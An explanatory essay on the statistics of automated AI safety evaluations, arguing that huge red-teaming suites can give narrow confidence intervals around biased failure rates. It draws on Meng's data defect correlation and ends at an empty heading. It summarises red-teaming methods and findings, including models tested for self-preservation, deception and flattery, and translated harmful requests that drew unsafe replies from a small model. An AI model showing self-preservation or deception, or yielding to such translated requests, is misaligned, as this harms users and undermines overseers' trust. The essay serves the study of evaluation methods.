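# Why very large automated test suites can give false confidence about the safety of AI models

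## What automated safety suites measure and what their results claim

An automated safety suite is a collection of prompts or scenarios that software runs on an AI model to measure how often the model does something unsafe, such as helping with a crime or lying to its user. Most of the models tested are large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A team of people writing and judging tests by hand may manage a few thousand, while software can manage hundreds of thousands. The result is usually a percentage, and how conclusive it is depends on where the prompts came from and what the percentage is a percentage of. Adding more prompts doesn't resolve either question, though it can make the margin of error so small that the result looks conclusive.

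### How a suite is made

Today's large suites grew out of work at DeepMind on red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before others do. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-stage procedure. A language model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) marks each answer as offensive or not. The target was a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model. Gopher also wrote the questions, producing half a million different ones from a one-line prompt that asked for a list of questions to ask someone. The chatbot's replies were offensive 3.7% of the time, for a total of 18,444 failures.

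Newer systems keep this structure but replace the single question with a conversation. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from a researcher's description of one behaviour, such as self-preservation. One model works out what the description means and how the behaviour would appear. The tool then generates a batch of scenarios meant to elicit the behaviour. A model acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and simulating the output of any software tools, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. For their published results, Gupta and colleagues generated three suites of 100 conversations for each combination of four behaviours and 16 models, a total of 19,200 conversations. The four evaluations took only a few days to conceive, refine and generate.

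Petri, a sister tool from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tests a wider range of behavior. Researchers write "seed instructions", which are plain-language descriptions of situations to test. An auditor model improvises a conversation with the target model from each seed, and a judge model scores it for deception, flattery of the user and other traits. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, together with results from 111 seeds on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger library of 181 seeds. Two auditors ran every seed and three judges scored every transcript, so each target model had 362 conversations and 1,086 scores. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses it, and a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, now develops it.

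Developers also maintain private suites and publish the results when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reports a harmless response rate of 99.53% (±0.08%) on the company's consumer site. If that margin is a 95% confidence interval, it corresponds to about 28,000 independent prompts. The same card includes much smaller suites for long conversations, in which policy experts specify a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays the user. The suite on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each.

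### Existence, rate and comparison

All of these results accurately describe what happened in the test, but people usually want to draw further conclusions from them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish descriptive statements (this share of these attempts succeeded) from inferential claims about cases beyond those examined and evaluative claims that a system is therefore safer or better. For safety suites, it helps to sort claims by what they assert about the model: that a failure exists, that it occurs at a certain rate, or that one model is safer than another.

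An existence claim needs the least evidence. One correctly graded transcript establishes it, however the prompt was produced. Anthropic makes this point about Petri, whose individual findings are informative whatever one thinks of its summary scores. A large suite helps here. Perez and colleagues knew that their question-writing model would favour some topics, so they generated hundreds of thousands of questions to make the neglected topics more likely to appear. They also warned that a failure seen only a few times in the batch might be more common once people used the chatbot. They wanted a large suite for its coverage and did not assume that its proportions matched those of real use.

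When a test finds no failures, that result covers only the kinds of requests tested. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, 75 harmful requests in English and machine translations of them in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The English requests produced no unsafe replies, while the other five languages produced 35 in 375 attempts, or 9.3%. Gaikwad calls this an existence proof rather than a measured rate, because translation errors and mistakes by the grading model could account for some of the 35. A tester who had run only the English version could have concluded that the failure rate on similar English requests was probably below about 5%, but would have learned nothing about requests in Swahili.

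A rate claim therefore needs a target population, meaning all the situations the claim is about, such as every conversation in the first month after release. The failure rate, written *p*, is the share of that population in which the model behaves unsafely. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that tests of this kind often don't define a target population. For attack success rates, which are the share of attempts to provoke bad behaviour that succeed, they ask testers to state what counts as success, the distribution of requests, and the conditions under which the attempts take place. Without this information, a percentage doesn't estimate any specific quantity.

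The 2022 experiment shows how much a measured failure rate depends on the distribution of test questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of half a million questions, and the usual formula puts the margin of error at about ±0.05 percentage points. But Perez and colleagues also trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, and in one such run the same classifier flagged more than 40% of the same chatbot's replies as offensive. By then, 78% of the questions contained the same word. Both figures are good estimates for the questions that a particular generator tends to write, but neither is an estimate of how often users would get an offensive reply.

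The results also depend on the test conditions. The 99.53% for Fable 5.1 applies to the consumer site, where a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) includes safety guidance. Without a system prompt, Anthropic reports 94.67% (±0.73%), which raises the failure rate from 0.47% to 5.33%, a factor of eleven. Both rates are measured on harmful requests, with conservative grading and some production safeguards switched off, so neither is the failure rate across all use of the model, and Anthropic does not present them that way in the card.

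To estimate from test results how often a model will fail in real use, a tester has to know how common each kind of request is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the share of test requests a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, the paper uses refusal rates of 97.8% on self-harm and 84.8% on sexual content, a sevenfold difference in failures. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm makes up 0.05% of queries and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, about 120, which does not follow from its own inputs.) The correction is rough, because it assumes that real requests within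 a category are as hard to handle as the test prompts, but it increases the ratio between the two failure rates by about two orders of magnitude.

Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. Some present that proportion as the probability of unsafe behaviour, typically without a confidence interval. Only 72 state which risks they don't cover.

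System cards routinely compare models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than for its predecessor, Opus 5, and describes a small drop on election integrity as within the margin of error. A comparison can still be valid when the prompts are badly chosen, if the choice distorts both models' results by a similar amount. Anthropic says that Petri's scores are meaningful mainly in relative terms, because their absolute level depends on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour, and that mix is "largely arbitrary". Comparisons can also mislead when the two numbers measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a drug trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

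False confidence comes mainly from rate claims. An existence claim has no margin of error to misread, and a comparison may still hold if its errors cancel. The accuracy of a rate claim depends on how well the suite matches the target population, and the reported margin of error does not measure that match.

### Why more prompts do not remove bias

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a model in its first month. The model fails in 5.5% of the one million long conversations and in 0.5% of the nine million short ones. That makes 100,000 failures (55,000 + 45,000), so the true failure rate *p*, which the testers do not know, is 1%.

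Suppose first that they could draw a random sample from those conversations, meaning that chance decides what gets in, with known probabilities. In a simple random sample every conversation has the same chance. Out of 1,000 they would expect 10 failures, but they might well see 7 or 13. The standard error is the typical size of that fluctuation, and for a sample of *n* conversations, small next to the population, it is

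standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

which here comes to 0.31 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) on either side of the observed rate. If the testers repeated the whole exercise many times, roughly 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Because *n* sits under a square root, precision is expensive: with 100,000 conversations, a hundred times as many, the standard error falls to 0.031 points, a tenth of what it was.

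Now suppose that the testers work before release, as they usually must, and that their generator writes only short conversations. However many it writes, the observed failure rate will settle around 0.5%. The distance between the average result of a method and the true value is its bias, here −0.5 percentage points, and *n* appears nowhere in it. To judge a method by both kinds of error at once, statisticians use the mean squared error, the average squared distance between result and truth:

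mean squared error = bias² + standard error²

Its square root is back in percentage points and gives the typical size of the total error. For the suite of short conversations the figures are these:

| Prompts in the suite | Standard error (points) | Typical 95% interval | Bias (points) | Root mean squared error (points) | Share of intervals containing the true 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.06% to 0.94% | −0.5 | 0.55 | about 38% |
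| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.36% to 0.64% | −0.5 | 0.50 | less than 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.46% to 0.54% | −0.5 | 0.50 | practically none |

As the last column shows, the interval from 1,000 prompts is wide enough to include the true rate fairly often, though more or less by luck. With 100,000 prompts, the total error is almost the same, but the interval narrows around 0.5% and excludes the true rate. The extra 99,000 prompts therefore give the testers false confidence, which here means a narrow interval around a wrong value. A simple random sample of 1,000 conversations, with its typical error of 0.31 points, would have served them better than the suite of 100,000.

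The bias could just as easily make a model look less safe than it is. A suite full of hostile requests will overstate the failure rate among ordinary users, and one that mixes hostile requests with unrealistically short conversations might err in either direction. In every case, the bias arises because a situation's chance of being included in the suite is correlated with the model's chance of failing in it. Statisticians call this the data defect correlation, and even a very small one can badly distort the estimated failure rate.

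Running the generator again will not show whether its scenarios match real use. Gupta and colleagues report the spread across their three suites for each model and behaviour, and it is mostly small, which is good evidence that the procedure is repeatable. However, scores moved a good deal when they changed the model that acts out the conversations. In one test, they compared ordinary models with versions instructed to show a particular quirk. For one of those quirks, conversations run by GPT-5 separated the two by about 1 point on the ten-point scale, while conversations run by other models separated them by about 6. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that there is generally no ground truth for how common a behaviour is in the models they test. Without it, a mismatch between the scenarios and real use could go unnoticed, because it would affect all three suites alike and leave the error bars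 unchanged.

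## How a tiny selection correlation cancels a huge sample

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) grew out of a question from an agency, which asked Meng, a Harvard statistician, whether to put more trust in a survey of 5% of a population or in administrative records covering 80% of it. There are sixteen times as many administrative records, but they were not chosen at random. To compare such datasets, Meng derived a formula that splits the error of a sample average into three factors, one of which is the data defect correlation. The formula can be used to estimate the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as a large self-selected dataset, and that size can be startlingly small. The paper's main example is election polling, where the true result becomes known on a set date.

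### The error in three factors

In a target population of *N* people, each person has an outcome *Y*, for example 1 if they plan to vote for a certain candidate and 0 otherwise. The population average of *Y* is the candidate's true share. Each person also has a number *R*, which is 1 if they are in the sample and 0 if they are not. If the sample has *n* people, the population average of *R* is *n*/*N*, which is the sampling fraction, *f*.

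The product *R* × *Y* equals 1 only for supporters who are in the sample. The sample average is the number of such people divided by *n*, and dividing both numbers by *N* turns it into

sample average = average(*R* × *Y*) / *f*

where the average on the right runs over the whole population. Subtracting the true average gives

error = [average(*R* × *Y*) − *f* × average(*Y*)] / *f*

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of *R* and *Y*: the average of their product minus the product of their averages. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the covariance equals *ρ* × σ(*R*) × σ(*Y*), where *ρ* is the data defect correlation. Since *R* is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Substitute that, divide by *f*, and the formula is complete:

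error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

with σ now short for the standard deviation of the outcome across the population.

An example with ten voters is enough to check the formula. Suppose five of them support the candidate, and a pollster reaches four people, only one of whom is a supporter. The poll shows 25% support instead of 50%, an error of −25 points. In the formula, *f* is 0.4, so the middle factor is √(0.6/0.4) = 1.22. The standard deviation is 0.5, and the correlation between being in the sample and being a supporter is −0.41. The product of the three factors is −0.25, which matches the poll's error.

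Meng calls the factors data quality (*ρ*), data quantity (the square root) and problem difficulty (σ). The quantity factor falls to zero when the sample includes the whole population. The difficulty is zero when everyone has the same outcome, so a single record gives the right answer. The sign of *ρ* gives the direction of the error. If supporters are more likely than other people to be in the sample, *ρ* is positive and the poll overstates their share.

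The formula is a rearrangement of the error, so it holds however the sample was collected, whether by lottery, from a website poll or from old records. According to Meng's *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* (2022), Hartley and Ross had already used the covariance step in 1954 to study the bias of ratios. The formula's only requirement is that the recorded outcomes are correct. Reinhart and Tibshirani regard this as a serious limitation in *Big data, big problems* (2021), because people often give wrong answers in surveys, and a correlation calculated from wrong answers is hard to interpret.

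A pollster can't calculate *ρ* from the sample alone, because everyone in it has *R* = 1 and there is nobody to compare them with. If they could, they could use the formula to find the exact error and subtract it. The true average has to come from another source, such as an election result.

### What a biased sample is worth

To convert *ρ* into a number of records, square both sides of the formula and average over all the samples that the same selection process might have produced. This gives the mean squared error:

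mean squared error = E(*ρ*²) × (1 − *f*)/*f* × σ²

where E(*ρ*²) is the average squared correlation. A simple random sample of *m* people, small next to the population, has a mean squared error of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

effective size ≈ *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/E(*ρ*²)

In a large self-selected sample, *ρ* usually varies very little from one repetition to the next, so *ρ*² from a single sample can stand in for its average. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) calls the result the bias-adjusted effective sample size. "Bias-adjusted" distinguishes it from what survey statisticians have long called "effective sample size", which measures how much uneven weights add to random variation. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small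 Area Estimation*, point out that the older measure does not account for selection bias.

Meng's best-known calculation concerns the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, all the polls of the last several weeks put together might have reached 1% of the country's 231,557,000 eligible voters, or 2,315,570 people. For the correlation between answering a poll and supporting Donald Trump he used a magnitude of 0.005, about what he had found in a large election survey. The effective size is then

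0.01/0.99 × 1/0.005² ≈ 404

So 2.3 million replies would estimate Trump's share about as well as 400 people drawn at random, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size. *Six Statistical Senses* (Craiu, Gong and Meng, 2022) adds that this comparison assumes all 400 answer and tell the truth.

In an evenly split race, the formula puts the error at 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, so the poll would show Trump on 47.5%. An analyst who treated the combined poll as random would not suspect an error this large, because the usual standard error for that many replies is 0.033 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.06 points. The true figure of 50% is about 75 standard errors from the poll's result, while a 95% interval extends only about two in each direction. Meng calls this the big data paradox, meaning that more data can make us surer of a wrong answer.

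The table gives the same calculation for smaller correlations, still with 1% of eligible voters and an even race. The last row uses the typical size of *ρ* in a true random sample.

| Size of *ρ* | Error (points) | Error in standard errors | Effective size | Share of replies lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.5 | 76 | about 400 | 99.98% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 15 | about 10,100 | 99.6% |
| 0.0005 | 0.25 | 7.6 | about 40,400 | 98.3% |
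| 0.000066 | 0.03 | 1 | 2,315,570 | none |

The 400 also has a simpler derivation. Rearranging the formula shows that *ρ*² × (1 − *f*)/*f* equals error²/σ², so when bias dominates, the effective size is σ²/bias². In an even race σ² is 0.25, so a 2.5-point bias gives an effective size of 0.25/0.025², or 400. A poll with that bias is no more accurate than about 400 random interviews, whether it reached ten thousand people or two million.

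In Meng's second illustration, the dataset covers a far larger fraction of the population, half of all eligible voters (about 115 million people), and *ρ* is 0.05. Then *f*/(1 − *f*) is 1 and the effective size is at most 1/0.05², which is again 400. The results match because, in an even race, both illustrations describe samples in which one camp's voters are about 10% more likely to appear than the other's, and both estimates are off by 2.5 points.

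Size does help once a dataset covers most of the population. Meng compares administrative records on 80% of a population with a 1% survey to which 60% of people respond. The quantity factor is 0.5 for the records and nearly 13 for the survey, so the records give the better estimate unless their correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. He then supposes that refusals have raised the survey's correlation to five times what random sampling would typically give in a population the size of the US electorate. The records would still give the better estimate as long as their correlation stayed below 0.0068, a limit higher than any correlation he found in the election survey. If the records covered 50% of the population instead of 80%, the limit would drop to 0.0034, and the choice would no longer be obvious.

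All these effective sizes apply to one task, estimating a population average. This is the main objection of Reinhart and Tibshirani, who run a large US survey on COVID-19. They designed the survey to track changes and compare places, where a constant bias cancels out. They found that a random sample would need nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did in late March 2021, far more than the survey's effective size for the national average. The effective size therefore measures a dataset's worth for a particular purpose, and anyone quoting one should name that purpose.

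### Why population size comes back

Pollsters usually ignore the size of the population because a random sample of 1,000 is about as accurate for a country as for a city. Meng's *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data* (2022) uses the standard comparison with soup, where a spoonful is enough after a good stir, however big the pot. But the formula does include *N*. The quantity factor √((1 − *f*)/*f*) equals √((*N* − *n*)/*n*), which grows roughly with √*N* if *n* stays the same, so for random samples something else in the formula must offset that growth.

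The offset comes from *ρ*. For a simple random sample, the exact mean squared error is

(1 − *f*)/*n* × *N*/(*N* − 1) × σ²

Set this equal to E(*ρ*²) × (1 − *f*)/*f* × σ², replace *f* by *n*/*N*, and almost everything cancels, leaving

E(*ρ*²) = 1/(*N* − 1)

Random sampling leaves a small chance correlation of around 1/√*N*, which shrinks just fast enough to cancel the growth of the quantity factor. For 231,557,000 eligible voters, 1/√*N* is 0.000066. The correlation of 0.005 in the polling example is about 76 times as large. Meng remarks that it would take a miracle for a self-selected sample of a large population to keep its correlation as low as 1/√*N* without some equivalent of random sampling.

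When nothing forces *ρ* to shrink, the population size returns. Dividing the actual error by the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size gives

error / standard error = *ρ* × √(*N* − 1)

and the sample size has vanished from the right-hand side. Meng named the consequence the law of large populations: among studies with the same average *ρ*, other than zero, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of *N*. About 14 million people voted in California in 2016 and about 1.4 million in Oklahoma. With *ρ* at 0.005 in both states, the error would be more than 18 standard errors in California and about 6 in Oklahoma.

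Under this law, two polls that cover the same fraction of their populations and share the same *ρ* and σ are wrong by the same number of percentage points. The poll in the larger state has more respondents and therefore a smaller standard error, so the same error is larger when measured in standard errors. The larger population makes the stated margin of error more misleading, even though the absolute error is unchanged.

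The argument also depends heavily on *ρ* staying the same. Suppose a pollster contacts voters at a hundredth of the previous rate and meets the same relative reluctance among Trump's supporters. The sample is still 2.5 points off and still worth at most 400 random interviews, but *ρ* is now 0.0005 instead of 0.005, because a smaller fraction of the population is in the sample. So we can't assume that a correlation measured at one sampling fraction holds at another. Election data can help test whether *ρ* holds steady across populations sampled at similar rates.

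The same point limits how much accuracy more interviews can restore. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) examined a 2024 election survey with 2,503 respondents in Pennsylvania and calculated that an effective sample size of 1,000 would require at least about 130,000 respondents there, more than twice the survey's 60,000 nationwide. Even this figure is optimistic, since it assumes that *ρ* stays constant while the sample grows fiftyfold. If Trump's supporters remained as reluctant to respond relative to other voters, *ρ* would rise with the sampling fraction, and the additional interviews would reproduce the old error.

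### How small is a correlation of 0.005?

Meng concedes that a correlation of 0.005 only looks tiny. In the hypothetical poll, 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond and 1.05% of other voters do. Response rates of around 1% leave little room for differences, so a gap of a tenth of a percentage point is relatively large. If the electorate is evenly divided, the sample is 47.5% Trump supporters and 52.5% other voters, and that five-point gap is a strong bias.

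A correlation of 0.005 seems tiny partly because people judge it on a scale from −1 to 1. When the outcome is either 0 or 1, *ρ* can't take every value in that range. For an even race and a sampling fraction of 1%, its largest possible value is about 0.1, reached only if the sample consists entirely of one candidate's supporters, so 0.005 is a twentieth of the maximum.

The objection is right about the presentation, and it makes the result less mysterious by showing that an ordinary bias of 2.5 points undermines the 2.3 million replies. But the sample would still be much less informative than its size suggests if the bias were a tenth as large, so that the two camps differed by half a point in the sample when they should be level. The effective sample size would rise to about 40,000, which is still a loss of 98%, and the realistic margin of error would be about ±0.5 points instead of ±0.06.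 A poll off by a quarter of a point would seem very accurate, but its stated interval would miss the true value because the error would be about four times the stated margin.

An ordinary selection process can produce a correlation of this size. In his 2022 slides, Meng uses the example of 10,000 COVID-19 tests in New York State, which has about 20 million people. With 1 in 2,000 people sampled, a correlation of 0.005 makes the tests equivalent to about 20 random ones. If 5% of the population were infected, a correlation of that size would arise if infected people were about twice as likely as others to get tested, which seems a modest assumption for a disease with symptoms. The tests would then show an infection rate of nearly 10% instead of 5%.

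### Why reweighting seldom restores the lost size

Survey analysts have a standard remedy for a lopsided sample, which is to count some respondents more heavily than others. If young people make up 10% of the sample and 20% of the population, each young respondent gets double weight or more. The formula extends to weighted averages with two changes:

error = *ρ*ʷ × √((1 − *f* + *CV*²)/*f*) × σ

Here *ρ*ʷ is the correlation across the population between the outcome and a person's weight, where people outside the sample have weight zero. *CV* is the coefficient of variation of the weights within the sample, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. When all weights are equal, *CV* is zero and the formula reduces to the original.

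Uneven weights enlarge the middle factor as much as cutting the sample from *n* to *n*/(1 + *CV*²) would, so weights whose standard deviation equals their mean in effect halve the sample. If the correlation stayed the same, the weighted estimate would be worse than the unweighted one. Weighting is meant to make *ρ*ʷ enough smaller than *ρ* that the error falls despite the larger middle factor, and it often does.

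Moderate reductions in the correlation *ρ* help because the effective size depends on its square. Reducing *ρ* by 20% raises the effective size by 56%, from 404 to about 630 in the polling example. Removing 90% of the correlation, without losing any precision to uneven weights, would raise it to about 40,000 out of 2.3 million, but recovering the full sample size would require the weights to remove 98.7% of the correlation, reducing it to 0.000066. Meng's 2022 comments give the general standard that an estimate from a self-selected sample matches one from a random sample only if the remaining correlation is of the order of 1/√*N*.

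The ideal weight for each respondent is the inverse of that person's probability of ending up in the sample. People who draw a random sample know these probabilities because they set them. With volunteers or old records, analysts have to estimate them from what they know about the respondents, usually characteristics such as age, sex and education. As Craiu, Gong and Meng explain, this weighting can avoid selection bias if inclusion depends only on information the analyst has. But if Trump's supporters are more reluctant to answer than other voters of the same age, sex and education, weights based on those three characteristics won't correct for the difference. Also, someone whose estimated probability is far too low receives an enormous weight and can dominate the result. Analysts trim such weights, but Meng sees no prospect of any of the usual refinements reducing the correlation to 1/√*N*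 in a large population.

Kawano and colleagues measured how well such corrections work. They treated 1,475,631 census survey records from California as a complete population, so they knew the right answers, and drew samples of about 74,000 in which a person's chance of inclusion depended on income relative to the poverty line and on one other variable. They withheld both variables from the correction methods. They set the strength of the selection to imitate opt-in survey panels with low, average and very high errors. The samples misestimated the share of people with public health coverage by 3, 6 and 19 percentage points, respectively, which made them about as accurate as random samples of 255, 64 and 7 records.

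The team then combined each large sample with a random sample of about 7,300 records, reweighted by age, race and sex, and estimated coverage in 281 local areas. The random sample alone, analysed with a similar statistical model, gave a typical error of 5.7 points per area. Adding the large sample reduced this to 3.3 points with low bias and 5.4 with average bias, but raised it to nearly 17 with severe bias. It made the intervals less reliable even when it reduced the error. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 81% of the time with low bias, 44% with average bias and 0.1% with severe bias, compared with 95% for the random sample alone.

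One variant did much better, with typical errors of 2.2, 2.4 and 4 points, because it included health coverage itself among the variables used to estimate the weights. This was possible only because the random sample also recorded health coverage, the outcome. That made it a reference sample, which is a small random sample from the target population with carefully recorded outcomes, used to check a larger dataset. Comparing the two samples shows how inclusion depends on the outcome, which the large sample alone can't show. Even so, when bias was severe, this variant's intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time.

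A more surprising remedy is to discard some of the data. Suppose that 60% of a sample have some characteristic, and that an earlier survey suggests such people were between 1.2 and 1.8 times as likely as others to be included. Meng shows that keeping a random 70% of them, along with everyone else, lowers the mean squared error for any ratio in that range. The sample shrinks, but so does the correlation, and the effective sample size depends on the square of the correlation. The analyst still needs information from outside the sample that gives a fair idea of the direction and strength of the selection.

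## What the result means for prompts and rare failures

Meng's correlation of 0.005 describes American voters answering polls in 2016. Using that number in the formula for a suite of prompts would not give a valid effective size, because the correlation depends on the sampling fraction and on how common the outcome is, and both are very different for prompts. The argument about bias still applies to prompts, but it needs a measure that suits huge populations and rare failures.

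### Why survey correlations do not carry over

The 2016 polls reached perhaps one eligible voter in a hundred. Any test suite covers a far smaller share of the prompts people could type. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of twenty words, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the prompts in any suite. The sampling fraction *f* is therefore almost zero, which means *R* is 0 for almost every unit in the population. Because *R* hardly varies, it can't correlate strongly with anything.

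Meng gives exact limits for outcomes that are either 0 or 1. When failures are rare and the suite is a small part of the population, the most negative correlation possible is

lowest possible *ρ* = −√( *f*/(1 − *f*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) )

and a suite reaches it by missing every failure. Suppose that a suite covers one in a million of the target population and that the model fails in 0.1% of it. The limit is then about −0.00003. So a completely blind suite has a correlation less than a hundredth the size of the one in the polls. A correlation of −0.005 is impossible here: the error formula would have the suite reporting a failure rate of about −16%.

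The benchmark of 1/√*N* has to be used carefully for the same reason. Meng points out that if the sample stays small while the population grows, the correlation shrinks at that rate no matter how people chose the sample. We then can't judge the sample by how small the correlation is, only by how many times 1/√*N* it is. If the suite above has a million prompts, 1/√*N* is 0.000001, and the blind suite's correlation is 32 times that.

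The data defect correlation also depends on how common the outcome is. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine a population of two equal groups, one of which is half as likely as the other to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer a survey. If response rates stay fixed while the share vaccinated in the more vaccinated group rises from 20% to 100%, the correlation rises from about 0.001 to nearly 0.004. They conclude that comparing correlations across places, dates or quantities doesn't show which survey has the sounder method. In their example, however, the survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true vaccination rate.

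A generator writes the test prompts instead of drawing them from a list of real conversations, so, unlike with voters, there may be no unit in the population to mark as included. Meng describes an extension by Hickernell, a mathematician, that replaces the list of units with a probability distribution. In this version, the error is large when the sample's distribution differs from the target distribution where the outcome is high. For a test suite, this happens when it contains too few or too many of the situations in which the model tends to fail.

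### The representation ratio

The representation ratio, *k*, measures that shortage or surplus. It is the failure rate that a suite's way of choosing prompts would show on average, divided by the true failure rate. If *k* is 1, there is no selection bias. The suite of short conversations in the earlier example, which reported about 0.5% when the true rate was 1%, has a *k* of 0.5.

The formula for what such a suite is worth does not appear in Meng's paper, but it follows from one that does. For outcomes of 0 or 1, Meng writes the effective size as

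effective size = (*f*/Δ)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

where Δ is a failing situation's chance of being in the sample minus a harmless situation's chance. Failures make up a share *p* of the population and *kp* of the suite, so a failing situation's chance is *kf*. Harmless situations make up 1 − *p* of the population and 1 − *kp* of the suite, so their chance is *f*(1 − *kp*)/(1 − *p*). The difference simplifies to

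Δ = −*f*(1 − *k*)/(1 − *p*)

and when we put this into Meng's expression, *f* cancels:

effective size ≤ (1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *k*)²)

It is a ceiling because random variation adds to the error from bias. It does not depend on the number of prompts. The earlier shortcut, σ²/bias², gives the same ceiling, since σ² is *p*(1 − *p*) and the bias is −*p*(1 − *k*). The shortcut doesn't use *f*, so it also works for generated prompts that match no actual conversation.

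The closest published parallel is in epidemiology. Dempsey (2020), in *Statistical Paradoxes in Coronavirus Case-Counts*, applied Meng's formula to COVID-19 tests, using the testing rate among infected people divided by the rate among everyone else. For a rare outcome, this ratio almost equals *k*. If 1% of people are infected and they are 5% more likely than others to get a test, Dempsey's effective size is 40,444, which matches the formula above. If they are 65% more likely, it falls to 242. Indiana carried out 95,879 tests in five days of April 2020. Assuming that infected people were 1.5 times as likely to get a test, and allowing for test errors, Dempsey calculates that the Indiana tests were equivalent to 168 perfectly accurate tests of people chosen at random.

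Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of conversations, and testers run one million independent prompts from a suite with a *k* of 0.5. They will see about 500 failures, compared with about 1,000 in a random sample of that size, and will report a rate of 0.05%. The standard error is √(0.0005 × 0.9995 / 1,000,000), or 0.0022 percentage points, which gives a margin of about ±0.004 points. The true rate is 0.05 points away, or about 22 standard errors. The ceiling on the equivalent random sample size is 0.999/(0.001 × 0.25), so the million prompts are equivalent to about 4,000 random ones. The first 10,000 were already equivalent to about 3,300. The remaining 990,000 add fewer than 700 to that, but they cut the reported margin to a tenth of its width.

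The table gives the ceiling for other values.

| *k* | Average reported rate when the truth is 0.1% | Ceiling if *p* = 1% | Ceiling if *p* = 0.1% | Ceiling if *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99 | 999 | 9,999 |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 396 | 3,996 | 39,996 |
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 999,900 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 99 | 999 | 9,999 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.2 | 12 | 123 |

The ceilings rise as failures become rarer, but this is not a good sign. Random sampling measures rare events poorly, so it needs more prompts to match the same relative error. Multiplying any ceiling by *p* gives the average number of failures in a random sample of that size, which is roughly 1/(1 − *k*)². When *k* is 0.5, that number is four, however rare the failures are, and few people would trust a rate based on four cases.

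The figures for a *k* of 0 may also mislead, because the effective size compares only typical errors. A suite that can't detect any failure is off by 0.1 percentage points when the true rate is 0.1%. An estimate from 999 random prompts would typically be off by the same amount, so the formula gives the suite an effective size of 999. It would give the same size to a guess of 0% made without running any tests. This does not mean the suite holds as much information as 999 random prompts, which would have a 63% chance of turning up at least one failure.

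The value of *k* also varies between models tested with the same suite, because it depends on where each model fails. Suppose that a model's true failure rate is 0.1%, and that a suite covers the kinds of failure that make up half of that rate. The suite contains enough tests of those kinds that its measured rate is also 0.1%, so *k* is 1. If the developers then repair all the failures of those kinds, the true rate falls to 0.05%, but the measured rate falls to zero, and so does *k*. Real repairs are less complete, but they also lower *k* whenever developers use a suite to decide what to fix. A ratio measured on an earlier model may therefore be badly wrong for its successor.

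### Suites that overstate the rate

Many testers write prompts to provoke failures, which usually puts *k* above 1. Overstating the true rate lowers the ceiling exactly as much as understating it by the same number of points, so a suite that doubles the true rate has the same ceiling as one that always reports zero. But *k* can rise far above 2, while it can't fall below 0. A suite that reports 5% when the true rate is 0.1% has a *k* of 50, and as an estimate of the everyday rate it is worth less than half of one random prompt.

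OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives a real example. The company built test conversations around difficult cases from actual use in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It rightly warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", but without a value for *k* a reader can't convert the published rates into everyday ones. The selection method may also distort comparisons between models. If testers choose cases because older models handled them badly, a newer model can score better simply because it fails on different ones.

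For safety, overstating the failure rate is usually less dangerous than understating it. If testers knew that *k* was at least 1, they could treat the top of the suite's confidence interval as a cautious upper limit on the true rate. Using only hostile prompts doesn't guarantee that *k* is at least 1. Gaikwad's English requests were all harmful, but testing only those would have understated the failure rate for harmful requests across all six languages.

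### What a clean result shows

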